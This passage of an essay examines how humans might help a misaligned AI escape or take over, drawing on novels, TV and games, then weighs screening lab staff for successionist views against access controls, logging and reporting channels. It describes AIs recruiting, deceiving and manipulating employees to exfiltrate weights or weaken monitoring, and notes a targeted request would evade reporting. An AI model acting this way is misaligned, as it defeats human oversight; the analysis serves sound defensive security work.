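Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* (2008) probably has the most detailed portrait of such a movement. The movement's spiritual founder is Ye Wenjie, a Chinese astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution. She later works at a secret military base, where she sends a radio message into space, using the sun to amplify it. Eight years afterwards, an inhabitant of the planet Trisolaris, acting alone, warns her not to answer, because a second message would reveal Earth's location and his people would invade.

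She answers anyway. In her invitation, quoted in the Cornell Daily Sun (2017), she offers to help the aliens conquer the world because "our civilization is no longer capable of solving its own problems". When an official at the base finds out, she kills him and her husband to keep the secret.

Ye later tells an interrogator that a society with such advanced science must have advanced morals too. The young Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar assumption about superintelligence. Ye had less excuse, because the only Trisolaran she had heard from had warned her that the others would come as conquerors. She is a conditional successionist, but she never checked whether the Trisolarans were as moral as she assumed.

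Her partner is Mike Evans, the heir to an oil fortune, who wants people to value all species equally. In LitCharts' *Earth-Trisolaris Organization (ETO) Term Analysis*, his father tells him as a boy, "We can have no seabirds, but we can't be without oil." Evans grows up to reject that attitude so completely that he wants humanity gone. Peter Singer's argument against speciesism wouldn't support that conclusion, because it gives human interests the same weight as those of seabirds, and Evans has stopped giving human interests any weight.

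Evans pays for the Earth-Trisolaris Organization (ETO) and turns a ship into a base for talking to the aliens, whose fleet will take about 450 years to arrive. Until then, members try to weaken humanity from within. They use a virtual-reality game about Trisolaris to find recruits and win sympathy for the aliens. An environmental branch is supposed to cause disasters that will make people loathe their own species, though its leader, Pan Han, mostly uses it to become famous for predicting the disasters. According to SuperSummary's *The Three-Body Problem*, the organisation grows "semi-openly" because most governments dismiss it as ridiculous.

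### Allies who want different things

The members agree that the aliens should have power over Earth, but they disagree about why:

- Adventists hate humanity and want the aliens to destroy it.
- Redemptionists revere the aliens, whom they call "Lord", and want to save them from their unstable planet.
- Survivors expect the aliens to win, and hope that helping them now will buy safety for their own descendants.

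Trisolaris has three suns, whose erratic movements have destroyed hundreds of civilisations there. Shen Yufei, a Redemptionist, supports her husband's attempt to predict those movements mathematically, which might let the Trisolarans stay at home. Pan Han, an Adventist, murders Shen because the aliens may never come if they don't need a new planet. According to LitCharts, Ye then has one of her followers break Pan's neck in front of a meeting of about 300 people. The Adventists have also been hiding the aliens' messages from everyone else, so the Redemptionists worship beings whose words they mostly can't read.

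Real successionists also disagree about what they want, though they don't murder one another. An employee who had spent years thinking about what would make a successor worthy, as Daniel Faggella has, might be horrified to find a colleague helping an AI whose only goal was to compute digits of pi, and might be among the first to report it. So it would be a mistake to count everyone who welcomes some kind of AI succession as a potential member of one conspiracy.

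The ETO gets little in return for its work. Ye tells her interrogator that all communication from Trisolaris stopped four years earlier. Police and soldiers arrest her, and an international force seizes Evans's ship. In LitCharts' *The Three-Body Problem*, she says of her own role, "I started the fire, but I couldn't control how it burnt", and she suspects that humans "might be mere bugs" to the aliens.

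### Why the recruits are educated

The ETO tries to recruit ordinary people and fails. The narrator explains that they still feel "an overwhelming, instinctual identification with their own species", while many intellectuals have already learned to look at humanity from outside. Richard Sutton's "point of view of the universe" is one such outside view.

But the narrator's explanation is a novelist's conjecture, and the plot needs educated traitors whether or not that explanation is right. The Trisolarans fear that human science will overtake theirs before their fleet arrives, so they want help from people who can interfere with it. A misaligned AI would likewise have more use for a security engineer than for a bus driver, even if both felt the same way about humanity.

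The Survivors also complicate the narrator's theory, because they tend to come from poorer backgrounds than the other factions. They can side with the aliens without a philosophy that looks at humanity from outside, as long as they care more about their own families than about everyone else's and believe the aliens will remember their help in four and a half centuries.

Many of the ETO's educated members have also suffered. One of them, an Israeli called Raphael, gave his dead son's kidney to a Palestinian girl in the hope of peace, then watched the violence continue. "Desperation turned me from a pacifist into an extremist," he tells the meeting. Quillette (2024) describes the ETO as a league of misanthropes, and calls it audacious of Liu to suggest that the horrors of Mao's rule could be a reason to think humans unfit to govern themselves. The ETO's outlook is much bleaker than the successionism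 of Hans Moravec or Sutton, who mostly admire what humanity has achieved and want machines to continue it. People who admire humanity have less reason to want it punished, though they could still be willing to see it end.

### John Greer's better ruler

The American television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) is closer to the case of the lab employee, because its traitors serve an AI. One of them, John Greer, is a former British intelligence officer who discovered in 1973 that his superior was working for the KGB, and killed him. After that betrayal Greer loses faith in nations, and he comes to think that an AI called Samaritan would govern people better than they govern themselves. The reviewer at Mark Watches sees Greer as obsessed with loyalty.

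Greer runs a private intelligence company, Decima Technologies, and very few of the people he uses share his belief. He secretly directs Vigilance, a violent group that opposes government surveillance, by sending its leader anonymous instructions. He then lets the group take the blame for a bombing that frightens a senator into authorising Samaritan, so Vigilance unknowingly helps to install the kind of surveillance it opposes. Some of Decima's agents have a more ordinary motive. The Person of Interest Wiki describes one who jumps off a roof rather than be questioned, because the company's insurance will pay his family only if he isn't caught.

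So Greer may be a better example than the ETO of how a convinced helper could matter. A single believer with money and authority can supply an AI with dozens of helpers who are merely paid or deceived. Samaritan also could not have obtained the senator's signature by hacking.

Once Samaritan is running, Greer asks for its commands. Its rule has some benefits in the show. The A.V. Club's *Person Of Interest knows there's only one answer to "what if?"* notes that in a simulated history where Samaritan has no rival, crime is down and employment is up, although more people go missing. Telltale TV's *Person of Interest Review* (2016) compares Samaritan's eventual plan to Noah's ark, with the humans it considers worthy in place of the animals. An employee tempted by the idea of a wise AI ruler might ask whom it would exclude and whether anyone could appeal.

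Some of those left off had been useful to Samaritan. It recruits operatives through a puzzle contest called Nautilus. io9's *Person of Interest Shows Us Why Stephen Hawking Is Worried About AI* reviews an episode in which a group of winners think they are working for a secretive start-up, until Samaritan tricks a government team into killing them as terrorists. Later, Samaritan kills people it considers disruptive or disloyal, which Greer calls a "correction". According to TVLine's *Person Of Interest EPs Talk Finale's 'Insidious' Corrections* (2015), the dead include an agent from the same government team, whose boss had begun to doubt Samaritan.

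Greer is discarded too, but he doesn't mind. He locks himself in a room with Harold Finch, the only person who can activate a virus that would destroy Samaritan, and Samaritan removes the oxygen. Finch escapes and Greer dies. The A.V. Club thinks he saw this as martyrdom. Warning the contest winners that Samaritan would betray them might have changed their minds, but it would have been useless with Greer, who wanted Samaritan to rule whether or not he lived to see it.

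Finch has built a rival AI, the Machine, which also has a devoted follower, a hacker called Root. Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest* (2016) contrasts her death with Greer's, since she died to save her god and he let his god kill him. But in the simulated history without the Machine, Root works for Samaritan and kills for it. She is equally ready to serve an AI in both histories, but she finds a different one. If any real people are like Root, their general opinions about succession would be a poor guide to whether they were dangerous, and a lot would depend on which AI they became loyal to first.

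### Saren and borrowed convictions

The video game *Mass Effect* (2007) raises a doubt about whether a helper's belief is really their own. Its main traitor, Saren, is an elite agent from a non-human species who betrays the galaxy's peoples to the Reapers, a fleet of sentient starships that return every fifty thousand years to wipe out advanced civilisations. Saren argues that resistance is hopeless and that the Reapers might spare those who prove useful. Park and Tegmark's defeatist also thinks resistance is hopeless, but takes no action. Saren's hope of being spared gives him a reason to work for the enemy.

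That would be a coherent if desperate argument, except that the Reapers can gradually take over the minds of people who spend time near them, which the game calls indoctrination. Saren fears indoctrination and sets up a laboratory to study it, but he believes the Reapers have left him able to think freely because they need his mind intact. Neither he nor the player can be sure how much of his argument is his own. In one version of the ending, the player convinces him that he has lost control of himself, and he shoots himself.

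The later games add the Illusive Man, a human leader who wants humanity to dominate the galaxy. He implants himself with alien technology that eventually controls him, and he too helps the Reapers. His opinions at the start are almost the opposite of a successionist's, so nobody could have predicted his treachery from them.

No real AI is known to have a power like indoctrination. An AI that wanted to win someone over would have to rely largely on conversation, which the person could show to a friend who might spot the manipulation. But people who have been talked into something usually feel they reached the conclusion themselves, as Saren does. Elon Musk seemed to have this in mind when he predicted that superintelligences would "one-shot" many people, perhaps including him.

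Knowing that someone has long favoured succession helps only a little in judging whether an AI persuaded them to help it. Sutton and Moravec held that view long before any AI could have persuaded them of it, so their opinions are clearly their own. A lab employee might also have held it for years, but would still have to decide that this particular AI deserved a password, and might well make that decision while talking to it.

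### Cypher's bargain

Cypher, in the film *The Matrix* (1999), has no such convictions. Machines have trapped most of humanity in a simulated world, and he belongs to a small crew of rebels who have escaped. He is sick of the cold, the food and the war, so he offers to betray the crew's leader if the machines will put him back into the simulation as someone rich and important, with no memory of the real world. He kills three of his crewmates, but a fourth, whom he wounded, kills him before the machines can return him to the simulation.

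Once his memory was gone, he couldn't know whether the machines had kept their side of the deal, let alone complain. Anyone who helps a misaligned AI for a reward has a version of this problem, because an AI that had won would no longer need the helper and no court could enforce the bargain. The Survivors in Liu's novel are relying on a promise too. Greer isn't, so he is easier to recruit and harder to turn against the AI. An AI that nobody trusted might therefore depend more on believers like Greer than a trustworthy one would.

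### Why the plots are poor evidence

Novelists would write about people who betray humanity even if only one person in a million would do it, because a thriller in which every employee refuses to help an AI would be hard to sell. The number of fictional traitors therefore doesn't indicate how many real ones there are.

The same caution applies to how the stories end. Greer, Saren and Cypher all die, and Ye ends up under arrest, partly because audiences like to see traitors punished. A separate reason to expect a misaligned AI to drop its helpers is that it would have little reason to keep them once it was secure. But it might treat them well as long as it needed more helpers, as Soviet handlers did with their spies. Writers also tend to give traitors a grievance, such as a murdered father or a treacherous boss, so that audiences can understand them, but a real helper might have had a happy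 life and found an argument convincing.

Jonathan Nolan, the creator of *Person of Interest*, consulted Musk and the DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, according to Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan's 'Person of Interest' predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025). Their advice probably made the show's technical details more accurate. But because Nolan consulted Musk, any resemblance between the show's picture of AI and Musk's fears isn't independent support for those fears.

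In io9's *Forget Skynet*, Nolan describes the plot of *Person of Interest* as a private war between two AIs, "both manipulating small teams of loyalist humans". Others who have connected the show to real technology focus more on the AIs than on the loyalists. io9's review compares the rise of Samaritan, one of the two AIs, to the dangers that prompted scientists to write an open letter urging care in developing AI. In *Person Of Interest's Creators Explain Why A.I. Could Be The New A-Bomb*, Maass, a researcher at the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, concentrates on mass surveillance.

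AI researchers have both contributed to Nolan's work and taken ideas from it. In his later series *Westworld*, robots become conscious after an update called "reveries" lets them access memories their makers thought were erased. Nolan told Semafor that some people working on AI memory had told him they were basing some of their ideas on the reveries, and that he didn't know whether to be alarmed or flattered.

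## Should AI companies treat successionist views as a security concern?

An AI company can't know which of its staff would help a misaligned AI. No frontier lab appears to have published a policy on employees with successionist views, and nobody seems to have made a detailed public proposal for one. The labs' published rules on insiders deal with access and behaviour. That is probably the right approach, because a test for successionism would be easy to cheat and would flag many harmless people for each dangerous one. But companies still have good reasons to think about the subject.

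### The case for paying attention

The British National Cyber Security Centre's official guidance, *Reducing data exfiltration by malicious insiders*, describes malicious insider activity as relatively rare but capable of having a major impact. This could be especially bad at an AI lab, because nobody can recall model weights after an escaped AI has copied them to computers around the world, whereas a bank can often recover stolen money. Only a few people could help an AI do this, so a company could check them all carefully.

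Successionism also removes one reason to refuse to help a misaligned AI. Of two employees who are equally afraid of prison, one might welcome an AI takeover while the other dreads it, and only the one who dreads it has a second reason to refuse.

Some people at the labs seem to hold a mild version of the view. The writer Jasmine Sun has interviewed frontier lab researchers at length and off the record. Zershaaneh Qureshi reports that a smaller group of them were indifferent to a future run by AIs or even preferred it. Sun calls these views "successionist-lite" and found them troubling. Someone who is indifferent to that future might be slow to raise an alarm.

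Governments already consider people's sympathies before trusting them with secrets. Under US security clearance rules, for example, sympathy with people who are trying to commit sabotage, espionage or terrorism can count against an applicant. This approach has some historical support, since communist sympathisers on the atomic bomb project were far more likely to spy than their colleagues. But the US rule covers sympathy with people committing particular crimes, so the closest equivalent at a lab would be approving of a real attempt to free a model. That is much narrower than thinking that machines may one day deserve to take humanity's place.

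### The case against asking what people believe

Successionism is a lawful philosophical opinion, and people can hold it without wanting to break any rules. Derek Shiller's argument for replacing humanity doesn't justify forcing the change on anyone, and Daniel Faggella wants international governance first. A questionnaire asking whether AI should eventually replace humanity would flag both of them. It would also predict little about what people would do, because general opinions are a poor guide to specific acts.

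A lab that punished successionist opinions would lose its most honest successionists and teach the others to keep quiet. In the early Cold War, the University of California told its staff to sign an oath that they were not communists, and in 1950 it dismissed 31 professors who refused. Many of them objected to the oath on principle, while a Soviet spy would have had good reason to sign. If successionists at a lab hid their views, their colleagues could no longer argue with them, and their managers might not hear when one of them started planning to free a particular model.

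Even teasing a colleague about successionist views, for instance by calling them "our man in the machine", might encourage behaviour that threatens security. At a 2025 debate hosted by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, the psychologist Rosalind Searle described a workplace where people used humour to cope with a difficult colleague, treating them as "007". This finally gave the colleague a way to fit in, but Searle thinks it also inadvertently encouraged the behaviour that made them a serious insider threat.

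### How many harmless people would a test flag?

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, 5% of them are successionists, and one successionist in 250 would ever help a misaligned AI. These figures are only illustrative, though one in 250 is close to the lower estimate of how many American Communists had secret ties to Soviet intelligence. They give

5,000 × 5% = 250 successionists

250 ÷ 250 = 1 willing helper

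A perfect test for successionism would therefore flag 249 harmless people along with one dangerous one. One helper is also just the average. If each successionist independently has a one in 250 chance of being willing, the chance that none of them is willing is

(1 − 1/250)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.37

So more than a third of the time, the company would investigate 250 people with nobody to find.

A real test would also make mistakes. If it caught 80% of successionists and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else, it would flag about 438 people, more than half of whom were not successionists. The table shows how the results change with the assumptions.

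| Who takes the test, and how well it works | People flagged | Average number of successionist helpers among them | Harmless people flagged per helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff, perfect test | 250 | 1 | 249 |
| The same, but only 2% are successionists | 100 | 0.4 | 249 |
| The same as the first row, but 1 in 100 successionists would help | 250 | 2.5 | 99 |
| All staff, test with the errors above | About 438 | 0.8 | About 546 |
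| All staff, asked directly; 60% of harmless successionists admit their view, but only 10% of willing helpers do | About 150 | 0.1 | About 1,494 |
| 200 staff with direct access, perfect test; 1 in 10 successionists would help | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| The same 200, test with the errors above | About 18 | 0.8 | About 21 |

With a perfect test, it makes no difference to the last column how common successionism is. What matters is how many successionists would act.

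The case for screening is strongest for the 200 people with direct access. By rough estimate, up to one in ten communist sympathisers on the atomic project acted on their views, and a company might gladly move ten people to other jobs if one of them would otherwise free a dangerous AI. But nobody has measured how many successionists would act, and no perfect test exists. If the company asked these 200 people about their views, and they were as candid as the staff in the fifth row, it would flag five or six and have a one in ten chance of catching the person who would help the AI.

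Screening would also miss people who would help a misaligned AI for other reasons. Even if successionists were fifty times as likely to help as their colleagues, the other 4,750 employees would include an average of about 0.38 helpers, so dismissing every successionist would leave more than a quarter of the expected helpers in place.

Paul Martin, who once ran the British government body that advises organisations on insiders, said at the CREST debate that when insiders are rare and a test has even a small error rate, "most of your positives are going to be ..." He also warned that wrongly accusing people upsets them and everyone who sees it happen. If one in 100 of the 249 harmless successionists became angry enough to damage the company, the screening would create about two and a half new threats while finding one.

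### Which warning signs are worth watching?

Martin now studies insiders as an academic. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) is mainly about AI systems that betray an organisation's trust, but it begins with research on human insiders. It reports that security staff still struggle to find reliable early signs of a human insider, and that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with only a slightly higher risk. Martin used to run the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) under an earlier name. Its *Ongoing Personnel Security* (2014) similarly says that any single indicator is extremely unlikely ever to reliably identify a potential insider. It recommends looking for clusters of behaviour, but adds that even these often have an innocent explanation.

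Much of the advice in this field comes from studying people after they have been caught, when the warning signs look obvious. Martin told the CREST audience that 100 employees picked at random would probably show many of the same signs. He said one American list of indicators included feeling tired and failing to return a library book.

No study appears to have compared belief, grievance, life crisis and conduct as predictors. Life crises are common among insiders, but also among everyone else. According to NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning*, people were under some kind of pressure in almost all the cases researchers have studied. Suppose 90% of insiders had been under serious stress, but so had 30% of all staff. A stressed employee would then be only three times as likely as the average employee to be an insider. When the average risk is tiny, that does little to help identify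 insiders.

Grievance seems more informative. NPSA found disaffection in many cases. Sometimes it was only mild disengagement, and sometimes it was the main reason for the act. Managers had often made it worse by failing to deal with complaints. Three-quarters of the acts in NPSA's study were by people who had no harmful intentions when they joined. *An outsider's perspective on insider risk*, an article about Martin's work, reports that only 6% of cases were deliberate infiltration. So a lab that questioned applicants about their philosophy would be asking too early, since somebody might join to make AI safe and decide three years later that the company was torturing its models.

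Beliefs can matter too. NPSA lists political and religious ideology among insiders' motives, though it says insiders often have several. The same article describes the case of Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. He had openly supported extremist beliefs, and his superiors failed to act on the warnings. But he had also sent alarming emails about martyrdom, which were much closer to a statement of intent than an abstract opinion is. A lab should act quickly on a specific offer to help a model escape, whoever makes it.

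Conduct is probably the best thing to watch. According to the security company NCC Group, research by CERT, a group at Carnegie Mellon University, found that a general decline in behaviour and several minor offences often came before a serious one. Typical signs were worsening relationships with colleagues and small reprimands from managers. *Assessing the Mind of the Malicious Insider* likewise reports that lesser misconduct commonly comes before a major damaging act.

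NPSA says a deliberate insider needs motivation, capability and opportunity. A belief is evidence only of motivation. An employee who requests access they don't need, or switches off a log without explanation, may be creating an opportunity as well. A manager can also ask about a particular request and check the answer, which is much harder to do with a view about whether AI should succeed humanity.

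An employer's response to any warning sign can make things better or worse. Shaw (2024) describes a "critical pathway" in which personal weaknesses and stress lead to worrying behaviour, which a clumsy response from the organisation then fails to stop. Martin thinks most people who show early signs need help from a manager or welfare team rather than discipline.

### What the law allows

Private employers in California can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, but some reasons are illegal. The state's Labor Code bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities or using the threat of dismissal to make them follow a political line. In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the California Supreme Court held that political activity includes supporting a cause, not only a candidate. An employee who campaigned for AI rights would therefore have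 a good claim to protection, and a better one than an employee who only believed that AI should inherit the universe.

California's discrimination law protects religious creeds but generally not secular philosophies. In *Friedman v. Southern California Permanente Medical Group* (2002), an appeal court ruled that a man's strict veganism was not a religious creed, even though he lived by it. Most successionists would probably lose a discrimination claim on the same grounds, though a member of a church that worshipped AI might win.

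British law protects more beliefs. The Equality Act 2010, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, bans discrimination over philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. Tribunals use a five-part test from *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), a case about an employee's belief in man-made climate change. The belief must:

1. be genuine;
2. be more than an opinion based on the information currently available;
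3. concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life;
4. be reasonably serious, coherent and important;
5. be worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with human dignity and other people's rights.

A forecast that AI will take over would probably fail the second part. A considered belief that wiser minds should peacefully succeed humanity might pass all five. The belief that an AI would be right to kill people against their will could fail the fifth. However, in *Forstater v CGD Europe* (2021), an appeal tribunal said that only extreme beliefs, such as those akin to Nazism, should fail that part. No tribunal seems to have considered successionism.

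UK data protection law would also make screening difficult, because it gives special protection to information about people's philosophical beliefs and political opinions. A company would need a specific legal ground to collect it. The Equality Act does allow proportionate steps to protect national security, which might cover a few very sensitive jobs but would be a weak justification for questioning all 5,000 employees. In both places, a company can still discipline someone for actions such as giving an AI a password.

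### Protections that don't depend on opinions

The standard defences against insiders predate today's AI companies. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005) recommended dividing critical tasks between people, giving staff only the access they need, recording what they do online and taking extra care with system administrators. A lab that followed this advice could require two people to approve any export of model weights, any change to the monitoring system and any restart of a halted model. These rules would protect against both successionists and employees whom an AI had bribed, frightened or tricked, and the company wouldn't have to tell them apart.

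Logs are useful only if someone reads them and tells the right people. NPSA found that some organisations had made no regular use of their own audit records. In others, one department knew about bad behaviour and didn't tell the rest. At a lab, an engineer might notice an employee's strange request for access and a manager elsewhere might hear the same employee talk about rescuing a model, but neither event would seem very alarming alone.

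Reporting channels could make it risky for an AI to ask for help at all. In the study behind MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, researchers at the American nonprofit MITRE sent employees three increasingly blatant recruitment messages, based on real ones from foreign adversaries. They put the reporting rate for insider threat incidents at no more than 39%. That sounds low, but if an AI approached five employees and each independently had a 39% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be

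1 − 0.61⁵ ≈ 0.92

or about 92%. At a reporting rate of 20%, it would be about 67%. An AI that approached only one carefully chosen sympathiser would face much less risk, so these channels are a better defence against indiscriminate recruiting than against a well-aimed request.

NPSA recommends a 24-hour hotline, independent of the department that investigates the reports. People also have to trust it. Searle's research in Britain and Italy found that codes of conduct were associated with more moral disengagement, in which people redescribe bad behaviour to make it seem acceptable. Informal ways to report problems worked better.

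A good channel would also take complaints on an AI's behalf. CREST's *Understanding disclosure motivations and their linguistic correlates* finds that people disclosed information out of ethical concern or a sense of responsibility, which challenges the idea that they do it mainly for revenge or money. An employee who thought a model was suffering might be satisfied if an independent person could investigate and order the company to keep the model's weights. This might not have satisfied Blake Lemoine, who went public after Google rejected his evidence, and it would not satisfy someone who wanted the AI in power. But it would give compassionate employees an alternative to secretly helping the AI.

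These measures do little to constrain executives and owners, who can change the rules. A company could require them to tell its board, and where possible the public, whenever they weaken the monitoring of AI systems or give those systems more autonomy, and to explain why. Directors and regulators would then judge whether the stated reason was good enough, without requiring executives or owners to reveal their views on humanity's future.

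Journalists and investors can also ask a chief executive whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity, and under what conditions. This is a fairer question for a chief executive than for a junior engineer, because the executive's views may affect decisions that no colleague can veto. The executive might lie, but staff and directors could cite a public promise to keep humans in control if the company later started to break it.
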